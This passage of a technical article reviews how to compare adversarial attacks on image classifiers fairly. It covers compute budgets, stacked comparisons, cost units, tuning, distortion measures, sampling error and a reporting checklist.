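| Attack A | 4.5/6 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/8 = 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Attack B | 5.4/6 = 0.90 | 2.2/4 = 0.55 | 2.2/8 = 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

In this made-up case, a new attack doubles the denominator on model 2, and B overtakes A even though neither has changed. Scores from different versions of the leaderboard therefore can't be compared, and small differences between averages mean little.

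### Why the scores do not rank transfer attacks

AttackBench measures how well an attack finds small perturbations when it can compute gradients on the target model. A transfer attack cannot use those gradients, and an attack can be good at one task and bad at the other. I-FGSM came within about three points of the best ℓ∞ score in AttackBench. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, however, it fooled the surrogate model every time but a related target model only 22.8% of the time.

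Keeping only the smallest successful perturbation would further disadvantage a transfer attack, because that perturbation barely crosses the surrogate's decision boundary and another model's boundary is likely to differ slightly. The wrapper also checks every image against the target, which a transfer attacker cannot do. Cinà and colleagues restrict the benchmark to gradient-based attacks and leave black-box attacks, which have no access to the target's internals, to future work.

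### Updates and ensembles with a shared budget

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes a continuously updated leaderboard but summarises results for only the original 102 implementations. The AttackBench project page also lists the original 20 attacks and nine models. Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues have since turned the framework into a modular Python package (*AttackBenchLib*), and Cinà and colleagues list SuperDeepFool, which was not among the original 20, as one of the attacks in an alpha release.

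The most substantial follow-up is *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) by Scionis, Melis and colleagues, a team that partly overlaps with AttackBench's. They object that AttackBench tests every attack in isolation and gives each the same budget. A tester can run several attacks and keep the best result for each image, so an attack should be judged by how much it adds to the others.

They therefore divide one budget among several attacks. Their procedure starts with no attacks selected and considers every way to give one attack more calls, in multiples of 100. It picks the option with the largest gain in average optimality per added call, and repeats this until the budget runs out or no option improves the average. If 200 more calls for one attack would add 1 point and 100 more for another would add 0.8, it chooses the second option. Under ℓ1, FMN's main run gets only 100 calls, even when the total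 budget is 12,000.

Scionis and colleagues chose these allocations on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per model. They compared the resulting ensembles with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that is the standard test for defences. These are the numbers of held-out models on which the 12,000-call ensemble did at least as well:

| Measure of size | Optimality over the whole curve | Accuracy at the standard ε |
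|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The comparison over the whole curve somewhat favours the ensembles, partly because the reference solution comes from the same pool of attacks as they do. AutoAttack also tests only one ε at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values and drew straight lines between the results. Where the true curve falls below those lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. Under ℓ∞ the scores often differ by only a few tenths of a point, so these details could determine which one scores higher.

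The comparison at the standard ε avoids both problems, but the budgets differ. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack averaged at most 6,691 calls per image on any held-out model, yet it left accuracy 0.2 points lower on average than the 12,000-call ensemble did. Under ℓ2, the smallest ensemble, with 4,000 calls, gives the more convincing result. AutoAttack used more calls than this ensemble on seven of the 13 models (between 5,872 and 7,006), and the ensemble left lower accuracy on all seven. AutoAttack used fewer calls on the other six, in one case only 372.

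The ensembles also provide the whole curve from one run, which AutoAttack can only approximate with repeated runs. The curve can matter for ranking defences. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. But AutoAttack remains the safer choice for a defence that may hide its gradients, because it includes an attack that needs no gradients and the ensembles do not.

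## How to set up a matched comparison

Retests that put attacks on more equal terms often changed the outcome, but they did not all make the same thing equal.

| Attacks | What was unequal | What the retest made equal | Who ran it | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admix and SI | Admix includes SI and used 15 gradients per iteration to SI's 5 | Core technique only, five copies each | Zhao and colleagues | Reversed: SI did better on all four undefended targets at 16/255 |
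| VT and DI | 20 copies for VT, one for DI | 20 copies each | Zhao and colleagues | Reversed: DI led by 7.8 points instead of trailing by 3.2 |
| VT, IR and TAIG | Many gradients per iteration, while most rivals used one | Type of augmentation and number of backward passes | Li and colleagues | Plain averaging beat all three |
| LI-Boost and MI-FGSM | 300 gradients for LI-Boost, 10 for MI-FGSM | 300 gradients each | Liu and Wang | None, but the longer run weakened MI-FGSM on Inception v3 |
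| NAA and its back-end alone | The back-end lacked standard input techniques | Five standard techniques for both | Li and colleagues | A lead of 19 points became a tie |
| RFA and a standard surrogate | The back-end lacked standard input techniques | Five standard techniques for both | Li and colleagues | Reversed at 8/255, unchanged at 16/255 |
| AI-FGTM and VT | Each paper had its own settings | Images, perturbation limit and iterations, but not gradients | Wang and colleagues | The newer AI-FGTM came out behind VT, which used 21 times as many gradients |
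| APGD and attacks that seek the smallest perturbation | Measure of success and number of model calls | One score and at most 2,000 calls | Cinà and colleagues | No common ranking existed before; APGD was among the best |

These retests also measured different things. SI beat mixing when each technique was tested by itself, whereas the test in which NAA tied measured what it adds to one particular combination. A fair comparison therefore starts with deciding what to find out.

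### Choosing the comparison to fit the question

| Question | What to compare | What to keep equal |
|---|---|---|
| Can A replace B? | A alone with B alone | Back-end and total cost |
| Does A improve B? | A and B together with B alone, where B also gets the extra gradients | Everything except A |
| Does A's claimed mechanism cause its gain? | A with a version of A that lacks the mechanism | Augmentation, copies, iterations and total cost |

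An attack can do well on one of these questions and badly on another, as TAIG does. *Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients* (2022) tests SI and LinBP with as many gradient calculations as TAIG-R, the version of TAIG with random noise. Both improved slightly but still did worse than TAIG-R. AOA was too slow for the full test, but going from 100 to 300 iterations had raised its success rate only from 32.07% to 32.19%.

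This is evidence that TAIG-R can replace SI. The evidence would be stronger if SI had been free to use its extra gradients for more copies, but the remarks about AOA suggest that they went into more iterations. Li and colleagues tested whether integrated gradients explain TAIG's strength, and their baseline beat TAIG without using them. So TAIG-R may well be stronger than SI, but integrated gradients are probably not the reason.

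### A fifth arm for stacked comparisons

Take the made-up attacks A and B again, with success rates of 40% for neither, 50% for A, 60% for B and 68% for both. Suppose that B computes one gradient per iteration and that A averages five. Over ten iterations, B uses 10 gradient evaluations and the pair uses 50. The four cells leave out what B could do with 50, so the experiment needs a fifth arm. All the numbers below are invented:

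| Arm | Gradient evaluations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 40% |
| A alone | 50 | 50% |
| B alone | 10 | 60% |
| A and B | 50 | 68% |
| B with the extra evaluations | 50 | 68% |

The stacked gain is still 8 points, but one can now split it into two parts:

stacked gain = (B with 50 − B with 10) + (A and B with 50 − B with 50)
8 = 8 + 0

Here the extra gradients account for the whole gain, so A adds nothing. If the fifth arm reached 64%, the extra gradients and A would each contribute 4 points. If it reached 71%, an attacker with 50 evaluations would do better without A.

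The fifth arm is a fair test only if B can make good use of the extra evaluations. MI-FGSM could not in the LI-Boost control, which used them all for more iterations. It is safer to try several ways of dividing the 50 evaluations, such as five copies for ten iterations or two copies for 25, and pick the best on separate images. If A also works with a single copy, another option is to run the pair with 10 evaluations and compare it with the original B.

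Results from Zhao, Mou and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Ghost Samples*, show how much a stacked gain can depend on the base. (This is a different team from the one that retested Admix and VT.) Their attack, GSA, averages the gradients of the current image and 14 copies with random noise. They added it to three bases, all of which contain momentum, DI and TI:

| Base | Gradients per iteration without GSA | Six ordinary targets, without and with GSA | Nine harder targets, without and with GSA |
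|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, DI and TI | 1 | 89.5% → 96.9% | 55.3% → 80.8% |
| The same with SI | 5 | 95.8% → 96.3% | 74.4% → 81.8% |
| The same with Admix | 15 | 96.3% → 96.9% | 78.1% → 82.7% |

On ordinary targets, GSA adds 7.4 points to the base attack that computes one gradient and about half a point to the other two. The gain may shrink there because success rates above 95% leave little room for improvement. That can't explain why the gain also shrinks on the harder targets (defended models and vision transformers), from 25.5 points to 7.4 and then 4.6.

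The table also includes a near equivalent of a fifth arm. The first base with GSA and the last base without it both use 15 gradients per iteration. GSA leads by 0.6 points on ordinary targets and 2.7 on the harder ones, far less than the stacked gains of 7.4 and 25.5. The match is imperfect because Admix adds its own scaling and mixing. A proper fifth arm would average 15 resized and shifted copies without noise.

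Used alone, GSA beat Admix by 83.4% to 78.8% on the ordinary targets with the same number of gradients, so it is a plausible replacement for Admix. Its lead over DI, which scored 72.6%, is harder to interpret because DI used one copy.

### Three ways to match budgets

The simplest rule is to give each attack the same number of copies and iterations. This suits questions about mechanisms, because both attacks then take the same number of steps and average the same number of gradients at each step. However, a copy can require more compute in one attack than in another, for instance if one attack passes every copy through several surrogates. Any single number of iterations also favours attacks that perform best near that number.

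Another rule fixes the total number of gradient evaluations and lets each attack use them in the way that works best for it. With 200 evaluations, DI could run for 10 iterations with 20 copies or for 50 iterations with four. An attack should also be allowed to use fewer evaluations than the total, since MI-FGSM often does best after ten iterations. This rule suits the question of whether one attack should replace another, but the result can depend on the total chosen, so it helps to test more than one. Liu and colleagues tested RAP at two totals. BMAT had a higher success rate when both attacks had 40 backward passes, and it stayed ahead when RAP had ten times as many. Finding the best way to divide the evaluations also takes many trial runs.

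A fixed total needs a rule for work done in advance, such as fine-tuning a surrogate:

cost per image = evaluations per image + preparation / number of images

If preparation takes as much compute as a million gradient evaluations, it adds the equivalent of 1,000 evaluations per image in a test with 1,000 images, but only one per image in an attack on a million. A paper should therefore report the compute used for preparation separately from the compute used to attack each image.

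The most informative method is to plot success against cost over a wide range. Two invented attacks show why a single budget can mislead:

| Gradient evaluations | 10 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 45% | 60% | 70% | 72% |
| Attack B | 52% | 60% | 64% | 65% |

B is the better choice with 10 evaluations and A with 200, so a paper that tested only one of these budgets could favor either attack, depending on which budget it used. Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of iterations, which reveals attacks that have not converged or have started to overfit. When attacks use different numbers of copies, the horizontal axis should show the total number of evaluations instead.

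Curves take many more runs, especially if each point uses the best split between copies and iterations. They can also cross, which leaves no overall winner. Averaging a curve into one score would hide the crossing and require deciding how much each budget matters.

### Units of cost

Counting model calls is a good default because the count does not depend on the hardware, but it needs clear rules about what to include. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) lists VT at 200 backward passes per image, which leaves out the ten gradients computed at the image itself. A counter wrapped around the model, like AttackBench's, records the calls the code actually makes.

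Forward and backward passes can also require different amounts of computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which studies attacks on language models, measures computation in arithmetic operations and counts a backward pass as about two forward passes. This weighting would separate two attacks from AttackBench that made almost the same number of calls. FMN's 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward calls would count as 3,000 forward passes, while FAB's 361 forward and 1,620 backward calls would count as 3,601, or 20% more.

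A two-to-one ratio of backward to forward compute is probably too high for most image attacks. It fits training, where the backward pass computes gradients for the weights as well as for the layers' inputs. An attack doesn't need the weight gradients, and without them the backward pass takes about as much compute as the forward pass. Some code computes them anyway, so it is best to report forward and backward passes separately and let readers choose the weighting.

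Arithmetic operations are a better unit than calls when the surrogates differ in size, since one pass through a large vision transformer can require many times more computation than one through a small ResNet.

Running time covers all of an attack's computation, but it also depends on how efficiently the code is written. Zhao, Mou and colleagues gave GSA, Admix and TAIG-R equal numbers of forward and backward passes. GSA took 0.56 seconds per image, Admix 0.57 and TAIG-R 1.42. They attribute TAIG-R's longer time to the calculation of integrated gradients. But apart from the passes, that calculation is mostly averaging and multiplication, so a less efficient implementation may be part of the reason.

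An attack that makes fewer calls can still take longer to run. In AttackBench's ImageNet tests with a limit on the sum of all changes, APGD made 1,366 calls in 1,086 seconds, while PDPGD made 1,998 in 339 seconds. Cinà and colleagues attribute APGD's longer running time to its original code and the repeated search for the smallest perturbation limit.

### Partial passes

Some attacks run only part of the model in an iteration, so even a count of passes does not accurately measure their computation. In *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, Hou, Gao and Liu (2025) measured how much the activations in each layer of a ResNet-18 changed between iterations of a direct attack. In the 17th layer, the relative change fell from 47% at the start to 12% three iterations later. In the first layer, it stayed at about 1%. Much of the computation in each pass therefore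 repeats computation from the previous pass.

Their attack, Spiking-PGD, compares each layer's current input aₜ with its input in the previous iteration:

recompute the layer if ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖ / ‖aₜ‖ ≥ ρ; otherwise reuse its last output

A higher threshold ρ skips more layers. A skipped layer's reused output does not depend on the current image, so ordinary software would return a gradient of zero in the backward pass. Hou and colleagues instead apply the layer's usual backward calculation to the gradient at the reused output.

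In the Spiking-PGD experiments, compute is measured relative to an attack with 20 full iterations. PGD with ten iterations uses 50%, as does Spiking-PGD when it runs all 20 iterations but performs only half of the full layer operations. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, Spiking-PGD lowered the model's accuracy more than PGD, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM did at the same relative compute, and the gap was largest at low budgets. A comparison at equal iterations would miss this advantage because PGD would get all 20 full iterations.

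The cost measure may flatter Spiking-PGD, however. A skipped layer saves its forward calculation, but the attack still performs the backward one. If the measure counts the whole layer as free, and both directions cost the same, a reported cost of 50% is really 75%:

(0.5 forward + 1 backward) / (1 forward + 1 backward) = 0.75

The fair comparison would then be with PGD at 15 iterations instead of 10. Checking each layer's change and storing its output also take time and memory. For attacks with partial passes, a paper should report the number of forward and backward operations and the running time.

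### Equal tuning on separate images

An attack's settings can affect results more than the choice of attack. Zhao and colleagues trained the generator attack GAP with perturbation limits from 4 to 32, tested it with a limit of 16, and found that its success rate varied by about 25 points. If researchers tune their own attack and leave the older one at its defaults, any advantage they measure may come from the tuning.

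Default settings may also have been chosen for a different model or budget. Zhao and colleagues found that the same middle layer of a ResNet-50 worked best for all the feature-based attacks in which they varied the layer. But when Li and colleagues tuned attacks on more surrogates, the best layer often changed. The layer used in an attack's original paper can therefore serve as a starting point for the search, but it isn't a safe final choice.

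Tuning has to use different images from the final test, because the best of many results is partly luck. Suppose someone tries 20 settings on 1,000 images, and every setting has a true success rate of 50%. If the sampling errors were independent, the best setting would appear to reach about 53%. Testing all settings on the same images makes their errors similar, which reduces this inflation but doesn't eliminate it. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by using 500 separate images for tuning. For transfer attacks, the target models in the final test should also differ from those used for tuning.

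Tuning effort can be matched by giving each attack the same number of trials, but an attack with four settings is harder to tune in 20 trials than an attack with one setting. Reporting the range of values tried for each setting and the number of trials for each attack lets readers judge whether both attacks were tuned thoroughly enough.

### Different distortion under the same limit

The usual perturbation limit caps how much each pixel value can change, but not how many values change by the full amount. An attack that changes every value by 16 and one that changes only half of them by 16 both stay within a limit of 16, but their root-mean-square changes are 16 and 11.3.

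Zhao and colleagues measured the distortion from 23 transfer attacks and PGD. The table shows six of these attacks at a limit of 16/255, with the root-mean-square change calculated from each attack's average signal-to-noise ratio. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS measures how differently a neural network represents two images, so a higher value means a more noticeable change.

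| Attack | Success on DenseNet-121 | Root-mean-square change | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.6% | 10.0 | 0.714 | 0.175 |
| DI | 99.0% | 10.2 | 0.713 | 0.176 |
| VT | 95.4% | 11.0 | 0.693 | 0.200 |
| MI | 85.7% | 14.6 | 0.576 | 0.290 |
| RFA | 77.7% | 15.1 | 0.751 | 0.226 |
| CDA (a generator) | 99.2% | 15.7 | 0.605 | 0.337 |

DI transfers far better than PGD with almost the same distortion by these measures. It also beats VT while changing the image slightly less, so unequal distortion doesn't explain its lead. MI's advantage over PGD is less clear because MI's root-mean-square change is 46% larger, though the difference shrinks to 19% at 8/255. Momentum probably keeps pushing many pixel values in one direction until they reach the limit, whereas PGD more often reverses. The two attacks can therefore differ in visible change even when they use the same number of gradient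 evaluations.

No single measure is enough to determine which attack is least visible. RFA has the best SSIM in the table but the second-largest root-mean-square change, perhaps because its perturbations are smooth and leave the image's structure intact.

Zhao and colleagues also showed ten graduate students 3,000 pairs of adversarial images made from ten photographs and asked which image in each pair looked better. Images from generator attacks did worst. The students already knew about adversarial examples, and ten photographs are too few for fine distinctions, but the result agrees with most of the measurements.

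The choice of limit can also reverse a ranking. On Inception v3, CDA beat DI by 97.8% to 69.8% at 16/255 but lost by 34.4% to 46.4% at 8/255. Testing several limits helps reveal such reversals. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical imaging models, used five, from a nearly invisible 2/255 to a clearly visible 32/255. Another option is to adjust each attack's limit until all the attacks have the same average LPIPS, and then compare success rates.

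Comparisons assembled from published numbers sometimes mix limits. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, compared four transfer attacks using results from the original papers:

| Attack | Perturbation limit | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|
| BIA | 10/256 per pixel value | 93.5% |
| ATA | 1,024 pixels, changed by any amount | 79.7% |
| LGV | Not stated | 72.4% |
| SSAH | 8/256 per pixel value | 19.1% |

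The means also cover different target models, and SSAH has a result for only one. Fenaux and Kerschbaum call the comparison "disparate" and suspect that BIA leads partly because it is a better attack and partly because the limits differ. Running all four attacks on the same models with the same kind of limit could separate these two explanations, which is not possible with the current numbers.

### Sampling error

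A success rate is an estimate from a sample of images. For a true rate p and N images, its standard error is:

standard error = √( p · (1 − p) / N )

With p = 0.5 and N = 1,000, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 3 points either way. With 5,000 images the margin is 1.4 points, and with 100 it is almost 10. Zhao and colleagues used 100 images per attack in their test against Google's image-recognition service, so Admix's narrow lead over the other input attacks there is well within the margin of error.

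If two attacks each had their own sample of 1,000 images, the margin for the difference between them would be about 4.4 points. Most studies test all attacks on the same images, which allows a more sensitive comparison. Images that both attacks fool, or that neither does, say nothing about which attack is better, so a paired test uses only the others. Let b be the number of images that only attack A fools and c the number that only B fools:

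difference = (b − c) / N
standard error = √( b + c − (b − c)² / N ) / N

In these two invented experiments, A succeeds on 540 of 1,000 images and B on 510:

| | Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | Difference | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that mostly fool the same images | 60 | 30 | 3.0 points | 1.9 points |
| Attacks that often fool different images | 260 | 230 | 3.0 points | 4.3 points |

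The success rates are identical in both rows, but A's lead is convincing in the upper row and could easily be chance in the lower one. Readers can't distinguish the two cases if they see only the success rates. For example, in Wang and colleagues' rerun on 1,000 images, an attack called PC-I-FGSM beat MI-FGSM by 1.2 points on VGG-16 and lost to it by 0.7 on Inception v3. Neither difference means much without the results for each image.

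Randomness in an attack adds a second source of error. When Zhao and colleagues repeated their runs, 16 of the 23 attacks gave identical results every time. The other seven had small standard deviations, which therefore reflect only the randomness of the attacks and not the choice of images. None of the original papers on these attacks included statistical analysis. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* does report standard deviations over ten random runs.

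More images do not make up for a small number of models. Testing 1,000 images on ten targets produces 10,000 results, but these are not independent, because an image that fools one target is more likely to fool another. The margin of error for the average across targets should therefore come from resampling images and keeping each image's ten results together. That margin still applies only to those ten models. Results for each target show whether one attack's lead is consistent or comes from one or two targets.

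### Reporting checklist

A paper that compares attacks should report:

- the question it asks, and every technique that each attack includes
- for a stacked comparison, all five arms
- iterations, copies and step size for each attack
- forward and backward passes per image, running time, hardware, and any preparation cost
- success at several budgets, or the reason for choosing one
- the settings tried for each attack, and the images and models used for tuning
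- success at two or more perturbation limits, with a measure of total change and one of visible change
- exact model weights, the list of test images, and each target's error rate on the clean images
- results for each target, without the surrogate in the average
- the number of random runs, a paired margin of error, and a file showing which images each attack fooled
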